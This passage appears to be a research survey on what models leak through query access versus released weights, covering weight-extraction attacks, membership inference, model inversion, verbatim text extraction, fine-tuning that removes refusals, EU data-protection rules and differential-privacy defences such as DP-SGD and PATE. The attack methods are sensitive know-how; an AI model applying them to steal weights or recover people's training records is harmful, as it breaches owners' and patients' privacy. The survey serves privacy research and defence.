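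Services have become more restrictive since 2024. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider still returning log probabilities, and only for a few models. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues write in *What do your logits know?* (2026) that many leading services expose the top 20 logits. Even with 20 tokens per answer, callers who can't use logit bias can't fill in the table of logits, because the 20 most likely tokens change from prompt to prompt. Researchers have still estimated hidden size, depth and number of weights through interfaces that return only the chosen token's probability.

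In 2024, Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens as a defence. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a caller could still rank the whole vocabulary by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again. In its experiments with the small model Pythia 70M, full rankings without probabilities were enough to find the hidden size and approximate the last layer. But collecting 65,536 rankings of the model's 50,304 tokens through bans would take about 3.3 billion queries.

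Limiting the length of the rankings also helps. For Pythia 70M, the top 370 tokens were often enough to rule out a very similar model trained on slightly different data. It took about 16,000 tokens to approximate Pythia's last layer more closely than the similar model's last layer did. A provider could therefore let outsiders verify which model they are using without giving away its weights.

### Recovering every weight of a small network

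Cryptographers treat a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and choose queries that reveal them. Their methods mostly target networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where some neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and one neuron that computes 2a + 4b − 6, whose output the network multiplies by 3. With b fixed at 1, the network's output is 0 until a reaches 1, then rises by 6 for each unit of a. The attacker finds this bend by comparing slopes at different points. At the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of a and by 12 in the direction of b, so the neuron gives b twice as much weight as a. The neuron's sum is zero at the bend, where a = 1 and b = 1, so the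 neuron computes some multiple of a + 2b − 3.

The true neuron computes twice that. The attacker can compensate by multiplying the recovered neuron's output by 6 instead of 3, which gives a network with the same output as the original for every input.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) used such bends to recover networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the idea to deeper networks by recovering the first layer, calculating and removing its effect, then repeating the procedure on the next layer. The attacker also has to work out which side of each bend the neuron is active on, which is harder when many other neurons are active.

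These attacks originally needed logits. Hard labels alone give no slope to measure, so the attacker looks for the boundary where the label changes, say from "dog" to "cat". That boundary is also made of flat pieces, with bends where a neuron switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first such attack, but the time needed to find which side of its bend each neuron is active on grew exponentially. A 2025 method removed the exponential growth, but its tests on trained networks used the networks' internal values to find those sides.

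Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on the images the networks were built for. The attacker must know the network's layout and be able to send any input, and the network must compute with high precision.

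### Why these attacks don't reach large language models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed why these methods didn't work on commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Most don't use ReLU neurons, and they use components the attacks couldn't handle, such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. They are also much larger than any network recovered so far, and their services return rounded numbers.

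Later work has reduced several of these obstacles. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks to smooth alternatives to ReLU. Attention has no bends to search for, so it needed different methods. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) deal with several heads at once.

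The largest result is from December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. They recovered a complete transformer block with up to 1,049,088 weights. Language models stack dozens of these blocks. At the largest size, the attack needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight. The copy's outputs were almost exactly right when the target ran at 64-bit precision, and off by at most 0.8% when it ran in one of the 16-bit formats common in language models.

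The attack still requires much more access than a commercial service gives. The attacker must know the block's design and be able to feed it any list of numbers instead of tokens, then read its raw output, which in a real model would go to the next block. The tested block had artificial weights and, unlike real language models, ignored the order of tokens. A second method, published in late 2026 by Lin and colleagues, handles several blocks together, but Zheng and colleagues note that its tests used small artificial models and extremely precise outputs. LLaMA 7B has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as the block, and someone querying it sees only the combined effect of all its layers.

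A model's size alone may not protect its weights for long. LLaMA 7B's weights take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits, so if the weights can't be compressed, an attacker who sees only text would need at least 7.5 billion tokens. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would reach that total if the replies averaged 50 tokens. The greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to choose prompts whose replies carry anywhere near 15 bits per token about the weights.

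### Whether answers reveal less than weights

For large language models, the evidence supports the view that answers reveal less than weights. The published attacks on commercial models recover nothing beyond the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Knowing that a model's hidden size is 2,048 reveals nothing about a patient or a user.

The premise fails for small, fully connected networks that accept any input and compute with high precision, because an attacker can use queries to recover an equivalent set of weights. Offering such a network as a service therefore amounts to releasing it to anyone willing to send enough queries. Hospital A's classifier is probably safe from current attacks, because networks for medical scans are usually much larger and structured differently. Its owner could make recovery harder still by rejecting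 inputs that don't look like scans and limiting the number of queries.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent membership inference, though, since the attack on the parrot photograph used only ten of the source's answers and none of its weights.

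## Query access compared with releasing the weights

An attacker who holds the weights can do everything a caller can do, and more. According to a well-known theorem, though, the extra access gives no advantage in membership inference. If so, an owner who answers queries with full probabilities exposes the training records to this attack as much as one who publishes the model.

### The argument that the loss is enough

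Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many different models. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assumed that the probability of ending up with a particular set of weights is proportional to

e^(−L / R)

where L is the total loss of those weights on the training records and R measures how random the training is. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one record was in the training data. If it was, L includes the loss on that record, and if it wasn't, L doesn't. The rest of L is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves

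probability of membership = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^((loss − τ) / R))

Here p is the share of members among the records the attacker tests, and τ is the typical loss on this record among models that never trained on it. If τ is 2, R is 1 and the model's loss on the record is 0.5, the probability that the record is a member is 82% when half the tested records are members, and 4% when one in a hundred is. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they could be, but the weights still affect the result only through the loss.

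The theorem covers less than its title suggests. Its "black-box" attacker can find the loss on the correct label, so the theorem doesn't apply to a service that returns only a label such as "dog". The attacker also needs a good estimate of τ for each record, which LiRA's comparison models provide. The theorem concerns only membership, so it doesn't show whether having the weights helps someone reconstruct a record.

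In one of the paper's experiments, on a simple classifier of trucks and boats with 400 images, an attack that used the weights was right 57.0% of the time, against 54.4% for one that applied a threshold to the loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loss attack used the same threshold for every image. The weight attack couldn't be used on neural networks, since two networks can give identical answers with very different weights.

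In March 2026, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* still cited this result, along with the fact that real attackers rarely have the weights, as a reason to study only black-box attacks.

### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the assumed formula describes a special training procedure that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes larger steps, runs for a limited time and gets its randomness from which records are in each batch.

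An example with two weights, A and B, shows why this matters. Suppose that moving B away from its best value raises the total loss 100 times as much as moving A the same distance, and that a small decrease in either weight reduces the loss on one patient's record by the same amount. Training on that record then lowers A 100 times as far as it lowers B, because lowering B raises the loss on the other records much more. An attacker finds one of the weights slightly lower than expected and wants to know whether the record or chance is responsible.

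Under the formula of Sablayrolles and colleagues, chance also moves A much more than B, which exactly cancels the difference in pull. A small drop in A is therefore as much evidence as the same drop in B, and the loss on the record captures all of that evidence. In the analysis by Suri and colleagues, chance moves both weights by about the same amount, so a drop in A is 100 times as much evidence as the same drop in B (as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio). The loss on the record is the same in both cases, so only someone who holds the weights can tell which one moved.

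One attack that tests whether a record was in the training data combines the record's loss with two quantities that require the weights: how far training on the record would move the weights, and whether the weights have shifted in that direction from where the other records would have put them. On a small set of shopping records, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 0.09% of the training records using the distance alone, 0.70% using the direction alone, and 16.65% using both.

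The table shows the share of members that the full attack and LiRA each found on three tasks at the same false-positive rate.

| Task | LiRA, from answers | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase-100) | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Photographs of clothing | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 0.63% | 0.51% |

Only the first difference is large. The researchers chose the digit task because it was the most likely to fit their theory, and it is the one where LiRA did slightly better.

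The attack also requires knowledge of every other training record. To check whether that knowledge explained the attack's success, Suri and colleagues gave it to a black-box attack as well, which reached an AUC of 0.737 against 0.791 for theirs. Access to the weights did help, but their attack does far worse without the knowledge of the other records. It also needs a measure of how every pair of weights interacts, which limits the exact version to very small networks. They present it as a way for owners to audit their own models. Their theory assumes that removing one record hardly changes the shape of the loss. They say this may fail for outliers, which are often the most exposed records.

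So neither the theorem nor this attack settles the question for models trained in the usual way. Suri and colleagues say it remains unclear how much better the best possible attack using the weights would do than the best possible attack using only the model's answers.

### Attackers who know less

In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) tested a weight attack that needs much less information. It uses the mathematical result that, when a network is trained until it fits its data, its final weights are roughly a weighted sum of the training records' gradients (the directions in which each record pushes the weights). Suppose a model's weights are (3, 2, 0) and three candidate records have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The only combination that gives these weights is twice the first gradient plus the second, so the third record was probably not in the training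 data. Real networks usually have many more weights than there are candidates, so the attacker can find a single best set of coefficients.

The attacker needs a pool of candidates that contains a good part of the training data. This is realistic in some cases, such as when a developer trained on an unknown part of a public collection. Such a pool would be harder to get for hospital A's scans.

LiRA depends on comparison models that resemble the source, so the researchers tested how well it works when the attacker can't imitate the source closely. They used CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, and a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

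| What the attacker doesn't know | Members LiRA found, from answers | Members ImpMIA found, from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Which candidates resemble the training data | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

An attacker who can closely copy the training procedure does better with LiRA, which uses only the model's answers, than with ImpMIA, which uses the weights, but an attacker who knows little does better with ImpMIA. ImpMIA's improvement in the last two rows may come from the larger pool of candidates, which affects the measure, but LiRA's decline is large. The two attacks had almost the same AUC in the final row (0.87 for ImpMIA and 0.88 for LiRA), so the weights mainly helped with the most confident claims of membership.

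Releasing the weights lets an attacker choose the method that best fits what they know. Owners who publish a model often describe how they trained it, which also makes LiRA more accurate.

The strongest reported result for language models is in *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026). The attack examines the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It checks how the attention pattern changes from layer to layer and when the attacker deletes or replaces tokens. Against Llama 2 13B, it found 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.996.

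That result is on WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are older Wikipedia articles and whose non-members are newer ones. AttenMIA trains a classifier on labelled examples, so it could have learned to tell old articles from new ones through the model's attention. On another test built from computer code, its best signals separated members from non-members more clearly than output-based methods did. But Zaree and colleagues reported the best of many attention heads, and some would look good by chance. The matched pairs of Banaei and colleagues would be a better test.

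### Reconstructing images

Domain-adaptation researchers cite model inversion attacks as a reason to withhold weights. These attacks usually start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it to make the classifier more confident that it shows, for example, a dog. An attacker with the weights can calculate the best change directly. DeepInversion, published by Hongxu Yin and colleagues in 2020, also makes the image match averages that many networks store from their training data, which gives far more realistic results. Some white-box adaptation methods generate images this way to replace the source records they don't have.

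NIST points out that images made by inverting a model usually show a typical member of a class, not a particular record. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent inversion. In 2022, Mostafa Kahla and colleagues inverted classifiers that returned only labels by searching for images that stay in the right class when altered.

A more serious attack recovers the training records themselves. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues reconstructed dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel from a network's weights. They used the same relationship between weights and gradients as ImpMIA, but searched for the images as well as the coefficients. Later work extended the method to several classes and to small classifiers built on top of large public networks. Golbari and colleagues note that all of these attacks work only with datasets of up to a few thousand images, and mostly with simple networks.

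A hospital with a few hundred scans might well build a small classifier on top of a public network, so this limit doesn't protect everyone. If the part the hospital trained is small and fully connected, an attacker might first recover its weights through queries. Keeping the weights private helps most when the model is too large or complicated to recover this way.

### Extracting text with full control

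Cooper writes that researchers extracted all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, over 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. In the original 2025 study, they gave the model only the first line of the first chapter, whereas extracting text from commercial services took repeated requests.

Holding the weights helps an attacker partly because they can choose how each token is picked. If a model gives the correct next token a 90% probability at every step, a service that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities produces a correct 100-token passage about once in 38,000 attempts. Always picking the most likely token produces it on the first attempt. If the correct token is sometimes only the second most likely, the attacker can use beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and discards the least probable ones. Many services let callers ask for the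 most likely token, but beam search needs the probabilities of many alternatives at each step.

The weights also give the exact probability of any passage in a single calculation, which Cooper and colleagues used to detect memorised passages that are too improbable to extract. The added privacy risk is limited because an attacker must already have a passage to calculate its probability, so the calculation can confirm that a known note was in the training data but doesn't reveal an unknown one.

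A privately run model also has no filter on its output, and its user can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Some services offer part of that control by selling fine-tuning without releasing the weights. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando and others fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and got it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Finding substitutes for the training data

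Developers often publish two sets of weights, one for a base model and one for a version fine-tuned on private data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between the two to search public text for material that would have had the same effect as the private data. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a large collection of public documents to label them.
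2. Calculate how training on each document would change the base model's last layer.
3. Choose documents one at a time so that their combined effect points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

The researchers then trained new models on 1,000 of the chosen documents. The table compares them with models trained on random documents that the fine-tuned model had labelled, and with models trained on the real data.

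| Task | Random documents | Chosen documents | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The first column shows ordinary distillation on random text, which needs only the model's answers. The gain from the first column to the second, about 9 to 20 percentage points, is therefore a fair measure of what the weights added.

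However, the chosen documents were hardly more similar to the private ones than the random documents were. On the news task, the measured distance in meaning between the two sets fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. The method finds public text that teaches a model similar things, which is useful to a competitor but reveals little about any one person. For an owner who fine-tuned on patients' letters, a membership attack on the same two files would be a greater risk.

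### Releasing a synthetic dataset

An owner can also release a small artificial dataset made from the real one, instead of the model or its answers. This technique, called dataset distillation, produces images that often look like noise but train a new model nearly as well as the originals. The best methods record how a network's weights change while it trains on the real data, then adjust the artificial images until training on them changes a new network's weights in the same way. One such method compressed the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into 10,000 artificial images without losing accuracy.

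Researchers have often assumed that this protects privacy. In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked such datasets by training their own models on them. They first worked out how the owner had made the dataset. As a model trains on the dataset, its error falls at a rate that depends on the method and network design the owner used. From a record of that fall, an attack model chose among 20 combinations of method and network design. Its accuracy was usually above 75%, compared with 5% for guessing.

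The researchers then trained a network on the artificial dataset and used its internal activity to infer which real photographs the dataset was made from. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they report finding 74.8% of members in one test. That is far higher than any result for ordinary classifiers mentioned so far, but the experiment's design gives reason to doubt it. According to the paper, they made the dataset from 80% of the photographs and labelled the unused 20% as members. The attack may therefore have detected some other difference between the two groups, such as which collection the photographs came from.

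The attack also tried to recover the original photographs by generating images, and up to 95% of these counted as successes. An image counted if a classifier trained on the real data assigned it to the intended class, so a convincing new picture of a dog would pass. The experiment is good evidence that an artificial dataset reveals how its owner made it, but weak evidence that it reveals individual records.

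Owners still have a reason to be cautious, because these datasets draw on weights saved throughout training, which can contain information that the finished model no longer does. An owner also can't take a dataset back after publishing it.

### What the owner can still do afterwards

The owner of a served model can respond to a new attack, as OpenAI and Google did after the attack on the last layer. The owner can also limit each customer's queries, look for suspicious patterns, ban accounts or shut the service down. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can retrain the model without that patient's records and replace the old version.

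Once a model's weights are published, its owner loses the control that query access allows. The owner can release a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but anyone can keep a copy, run it without limits and attack it in private. The copy is also exposed to any attack that researchers invent later. LiRA, for example, increased the risk to the training records of classifiers that were already public.

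Even when a model is offered only as a service, its owner has limited control. Query limits don't stop an attack such as OSLO, which needs only one query per record. Withdrawing the service doesn't delete the answers it has already given or the student models trained on them. If a student model has picked up traces of a patient's record and its owner publishes the model, the hospital can't take those traces back.

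Updating a model can reveal whose data was added. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of ten patients as 50 and, after one more joins, publishes the new average as 52. The new patient must be 11 × 52 − 10 × 50 = 72. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies the same effect when an owner releases successive versions of a model. It proves that, for simple averages, the versions just before and just after a record is added contain all the available evidence about it, so later versions don't hide it. An attacker may know roughly when the record was added, for example from the date a customer subscribed.

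They also trained small models to classify clothing photographs and compared attacks on the same two versions. Attacks that used the weights detected more leakage than attacks that used only the loss. An outsider can compare two versions of a served model only if they queried the first while it was available, whereas published versions stay available to everyone.

### What users and outsiders lose

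With query access, hospital B has to send its scans to hospital A, while downloading the weights would let B keep the scans in-house. Technical methods can hide the scans from A, but they have drawbacks too.

Query access also makes a model harder to check. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than answers. The membership results above support this for privacy, since an auditor who doesn't know how a company trained its model would have found more of the exposed records with the weights than with answers alone. The owner can also change a served model without telling anyone, as Anthropic did when it gave suspected distillers worse answers.

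Some of these problems can be solved without publishing the weights. An owner could let selected auditors work with the weights on its own machines, and could tell customers about every change. But a hospital that must keep its patients' scans in-house needs either the weights or a trustworthy way to hide its queries.

### The European test

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed both kinds of access in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concerns when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, so that data-protection law no longer applies to the model itself. According to the opinion, two things must both be very unlikely:

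- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training records directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, taking into account all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case and can consider how the developer chose the data and trained the model, who has access to it, and how well it resisted attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training text.

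A service that passes the first part of the test by keeping its weights secret can still fail the second. Secrecy does not guarantee passing the first part either, because under the opinion authorities should also consider unintended third parties who gain access to the model. Publishing the weights makes both parts harder to pass, because the owner no longer knows who has the model or what they will try to do with it.

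The requirement that a model be safe for every person matters most for the evidence in this field, because a model that looks safe on average can still fail the test on a few unusual records, like the mislabelled and odd photographs that Aerni and colleagues studied.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that data with names replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, because it depends on whether the holder can identify the people. The case didn't involve AI models, but if courts apply the same reasoning to them, a model could count as personal data for a company that has the means to extract records but not for a customer who can only ask for labels.

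### Leaks by type

The table assumes that the owner keeps the training records in both cases.

| What could leak | Through answers | Through released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record trained a classifier | Attacks work with probabilities and often with labels alone, especially on unusual records | The same attacks, plus others that help someone who knows little about the training |
| Whether a document trained a language model | Hard to detect if the model saw it once, easier with repetition | Internal signals may help, but the best results come from a doubtful benchmark |
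| Word-for-word text | Long passages of famous books, unless the provider blocks them | A whole famous book from its first line, with no filter |
| Images of a typical class member | Possible, even from labels | Easier and more realistic |
| Actual training images | Possible in principle if the attacker first recovers the weights of a small network | Demonstrated for small networks trained on up to a few thousand images |
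| Public substitutes for private fine-tuning data | Random public text with the model's labels | Better-chosen text, if the base model is public too |
| The model itself | Its behaviour, and all the weights of some small networks | Everything |
| The user's own inputs | The owner receives them | Nobody else receives them |
| Further leaks after someone finds a new attack | The owner can change or withdraw the service, but not recall past answers | The owner can't stop them |

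## Limits on leakage that can be proved

Nobody can withdraw a published model or student, so resistance to today's attacks is weak reassurance. Differential privacy limits leakage under every attack, including future ones.

### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a procedure that turns a set of records into a result, such as a trained model or an answer to a query, and that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

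P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that one record hardly changes the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a hospital's model, trained without one patient's note, would write that patient's six-digit ID number on average once in a million attempts. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, a model trained with the note would write it on average at most 7.4 times in a million.

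The same inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of results that lead an attacker to say a record was in the data. The attack's true-positive rate is then at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) also gives a limit of 1 − (1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε) on the accuracy of an attacker who starts from even odds. The table shows both limits when δ is negligible.

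| ε | Most members an attack can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest possible accuracy from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits apply to every record, including the unusual ones that averages hide. An ε of 8 or more rules out almost nothing in the worst case. An attack can also put a lower bound on ε. LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its true-positive rate was 84 times its false-positive rate, so the ordinary training it attacked can't have had an ε below about 4.4.

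Differential privacy suits knowledge transfer because of its post-processing property. Anything a person computes from a protected result, without going back to the records, keeps the same guarantee. Suppose a user follows some recipe to turn a set of answers into a student. The student falls in a set T exactly when the answers fall in the set S that the recipe maps into T, and the differential privacy inequality already covers S. The user can therefore train any kind of student, publish it and distil it again without raising ε. The data processing inequality limits a student to what the answers reveal, which could be a lot, while differential privacy also sets a numerical limit on how much they reveal.

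### Noise during training

In the standard method, DP-SGD, the developer computes each record's gradient separately and scales any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The developer then adds up the gradients in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to adjust the weights. No record can shift the sum by more than the limit, so the noise can hide any single record's contribution. The guarantee applies to the finished weights, so the owner can publish them or answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy.

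*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights that went through its whole initial training this way. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of text, because a fixed amount of noise has less effect when it is spread over more gradients. The table compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model without the guarantee, and the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

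| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The team judges the model to be about as good as ordinary models from about five years earlier, but they found no memorised text when they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages. They found some in all the other Gemma models using the same test.

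The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. Seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e¹⁴, or more than a million, so the guarantee gives such a document almost no protection. Most documents appeared fewer than three times, but a patient whose history fills many sequences would have the same problem.

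The largest loss in the table is on trivia, and other evidence also points to a loss of factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2, which came out before those articles were written, scored 39.1%.

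They also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. When ε was 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. But each pass used only about 580 sentences, and hiding one sentence among 580 takes far more noise, relative to the signal, than hiding one sequence among the roughly 13 billion in VaultGemma's data. The result therefore applies more to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a small archive than to a company training on the web.

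### Noise in the answers

An owner can also train normally and add noise to the answers, which researchers call private prediction. Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman introduced the idea in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) and suggested it for services whose users each ask few questions and don't share the answers. These conditions matter because privacy losses add up across answers. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, ten answers have a combined ε of at most 1, and a hundred have at most 10.

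The best-known way to keep the total down is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe how it works:

1. The owner splits the private records into separate parts and trains one model on each.
2. For each public, unlabelled input, every model votes for a class. The owner adds random noise to each class's count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count.
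3. The owner trains a student on the public inputs and the released labels, publishes the student and keeps the voting models private.

Suppose hospital A trains 250 models, each on a separate part of its data, and for one scan 170 of them vote for pneumonia, 60 for bronchitis and 20 for a healthy lung. A adds noise to each count that averages zero and is typically about 20 votes in size. If the noise is −12, +25 and +9, the counts become 158, 85 and 29, and A releases "pneumonia". If all of a patient's scans are in the same part, removing that patient can change only one model's vote, for example from pneumonia to bronchitis. The original counts would then be 169, 61 and 20, and the answer would almost certainly be the same.

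If the votes had been 86, 85 and 79, one patient could have changed the result of a count without noise. With the noise, one changed vote alters the probability of any label by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

A label that nearly all the models would choose reveals almost nothing about any one patient. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues used this to calculate a much lower total ε than general formulas give. The table shows their results with 250 models and the same amount of noise as in the example.

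| | Handwritten digits, 100 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total ε, adding up the losses | 10 | 100 |
| Total ε, general formula that allows a small δ | 5.8 | 26 |
| Total ε, taking agreement into account | 2.04 | 8.19 |
| Student's accuracy | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy of a model without privacy | 99.2% | 92.8% |

On the digits, each voting model alone was 83.9% accurate and the noisy vote was 93.2% accurate. The student beat both because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled digits. The ε that accounts for agreement depends on the private records, so publishing it reveals a little about them. The figures above don't include this small leak.

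The owner can reduce leakage further by refusing to answer some queries. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018), the owner releases a label only if the leading class has enough votes, and adds noise to that check too. The withheld labels would often have been wrong anyway. On images of house numbers, the student received 3,098 labels at an ε of 4.96, and its accuracy rose to 91.6%.

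PATE mainly needs enough data to train many separate models, and public inputs for the student. A hospital with a few hundred scans, for example, can't usefully split them among 250 models.

### Private answers or private training

The choice between noisy voting and private training depends mostly on the number of queries. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compared them at an ε of 1. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits with δ set to zero, noisy voting was more accurate up to about 80 queries, and private training was more accurate after that. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, private training was at least as accurate at any number of queries. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, private training was more accurate after about five queries. Both approaches performed poorly on that task, and even at an ε of 5 the best private network was less accurate than the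 ordinary one by at least 30%.

Their noisy vote did not use PATE's calculation, and they suspect that their totals for private answers were too pessimistic. With PATE's student, the total privacy loss also stops growing once the owner has finished labelling. In theory, standard methods for private prediction can answer at most about n² queries for n training records, according to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), which studies designs without that limit.

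Zhu and colleagues make a new case for private answers, using a different guarantee called PAC privacy. The owner draws 128 overlapping subsets, each containing half of the records, trains a model on each and secretly picks one subset as the real training set. For every query, the owner measures how much the 128 models disagree and adds just enough noise to limit what the answer reveals about which subset was picked. On CIFAR-10, the service could answer a million queries at 87.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for an ordinary model, while no membership attack could be right more than 51.08% of the time. A student model trained on 210,000 noisy labels for public photographs reached 91.9% accuracy, and the owner could publish that model.

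The method releases only labels. Models trained on different halves often agree on the label but not on its probability, so releasing probabilities would require much more noise.

Zhu and colleagues compare the 51.08% cap to an ε of 0.04, but the two guarantees are not equivalent. PAC privacy limits average leakage over the owner's secret choice, while differential privacy limits every possible result for every data set. By itself, the PAC limit for a million queries would allow a service to reveal one person's membership outright in about one deployment in 3,000. Differential privacy with a δ of 10⁻⁵ would allow this in only about one in 100,000.

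Each token a language model generates counts as an answer, so a fixed privacy budget has to cover many more answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) tested PMixED, a differentially private method that pulls the predictions of privately fine-tuned models towards those of a public model. PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of the private data, and only 1% to 3% when the budget had to cover a million tokens. The paper's own method, based on PAC privacy, kept 98%.

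They also made some of their models memorise a planted string. At a setting where an attacker could not tell whether the chosen model had trained on the string, the service still wrote it out about as often. This is probably because each record is in half of the 128 training sets, so many of the models could write the string whichever one the owner had picked. A cap on membership inference alone would be little reassurance to someone whose phone number is in the data. Differential privacy also limits this kind of leak if the text is in only one record, as the example of the ID number shows.

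### Noise in the questions

Protecting the training run or the answers doesn't protect the patients' scans that hospital B sends to A. In *LDPKiT* (Li, Mehta and Lie, 2024), the user adds noise to each image before sending it. The guarantee, called local differential privacy, applies the same inequality to any two images the user might have sent, so the provider can't be confident which one it received.

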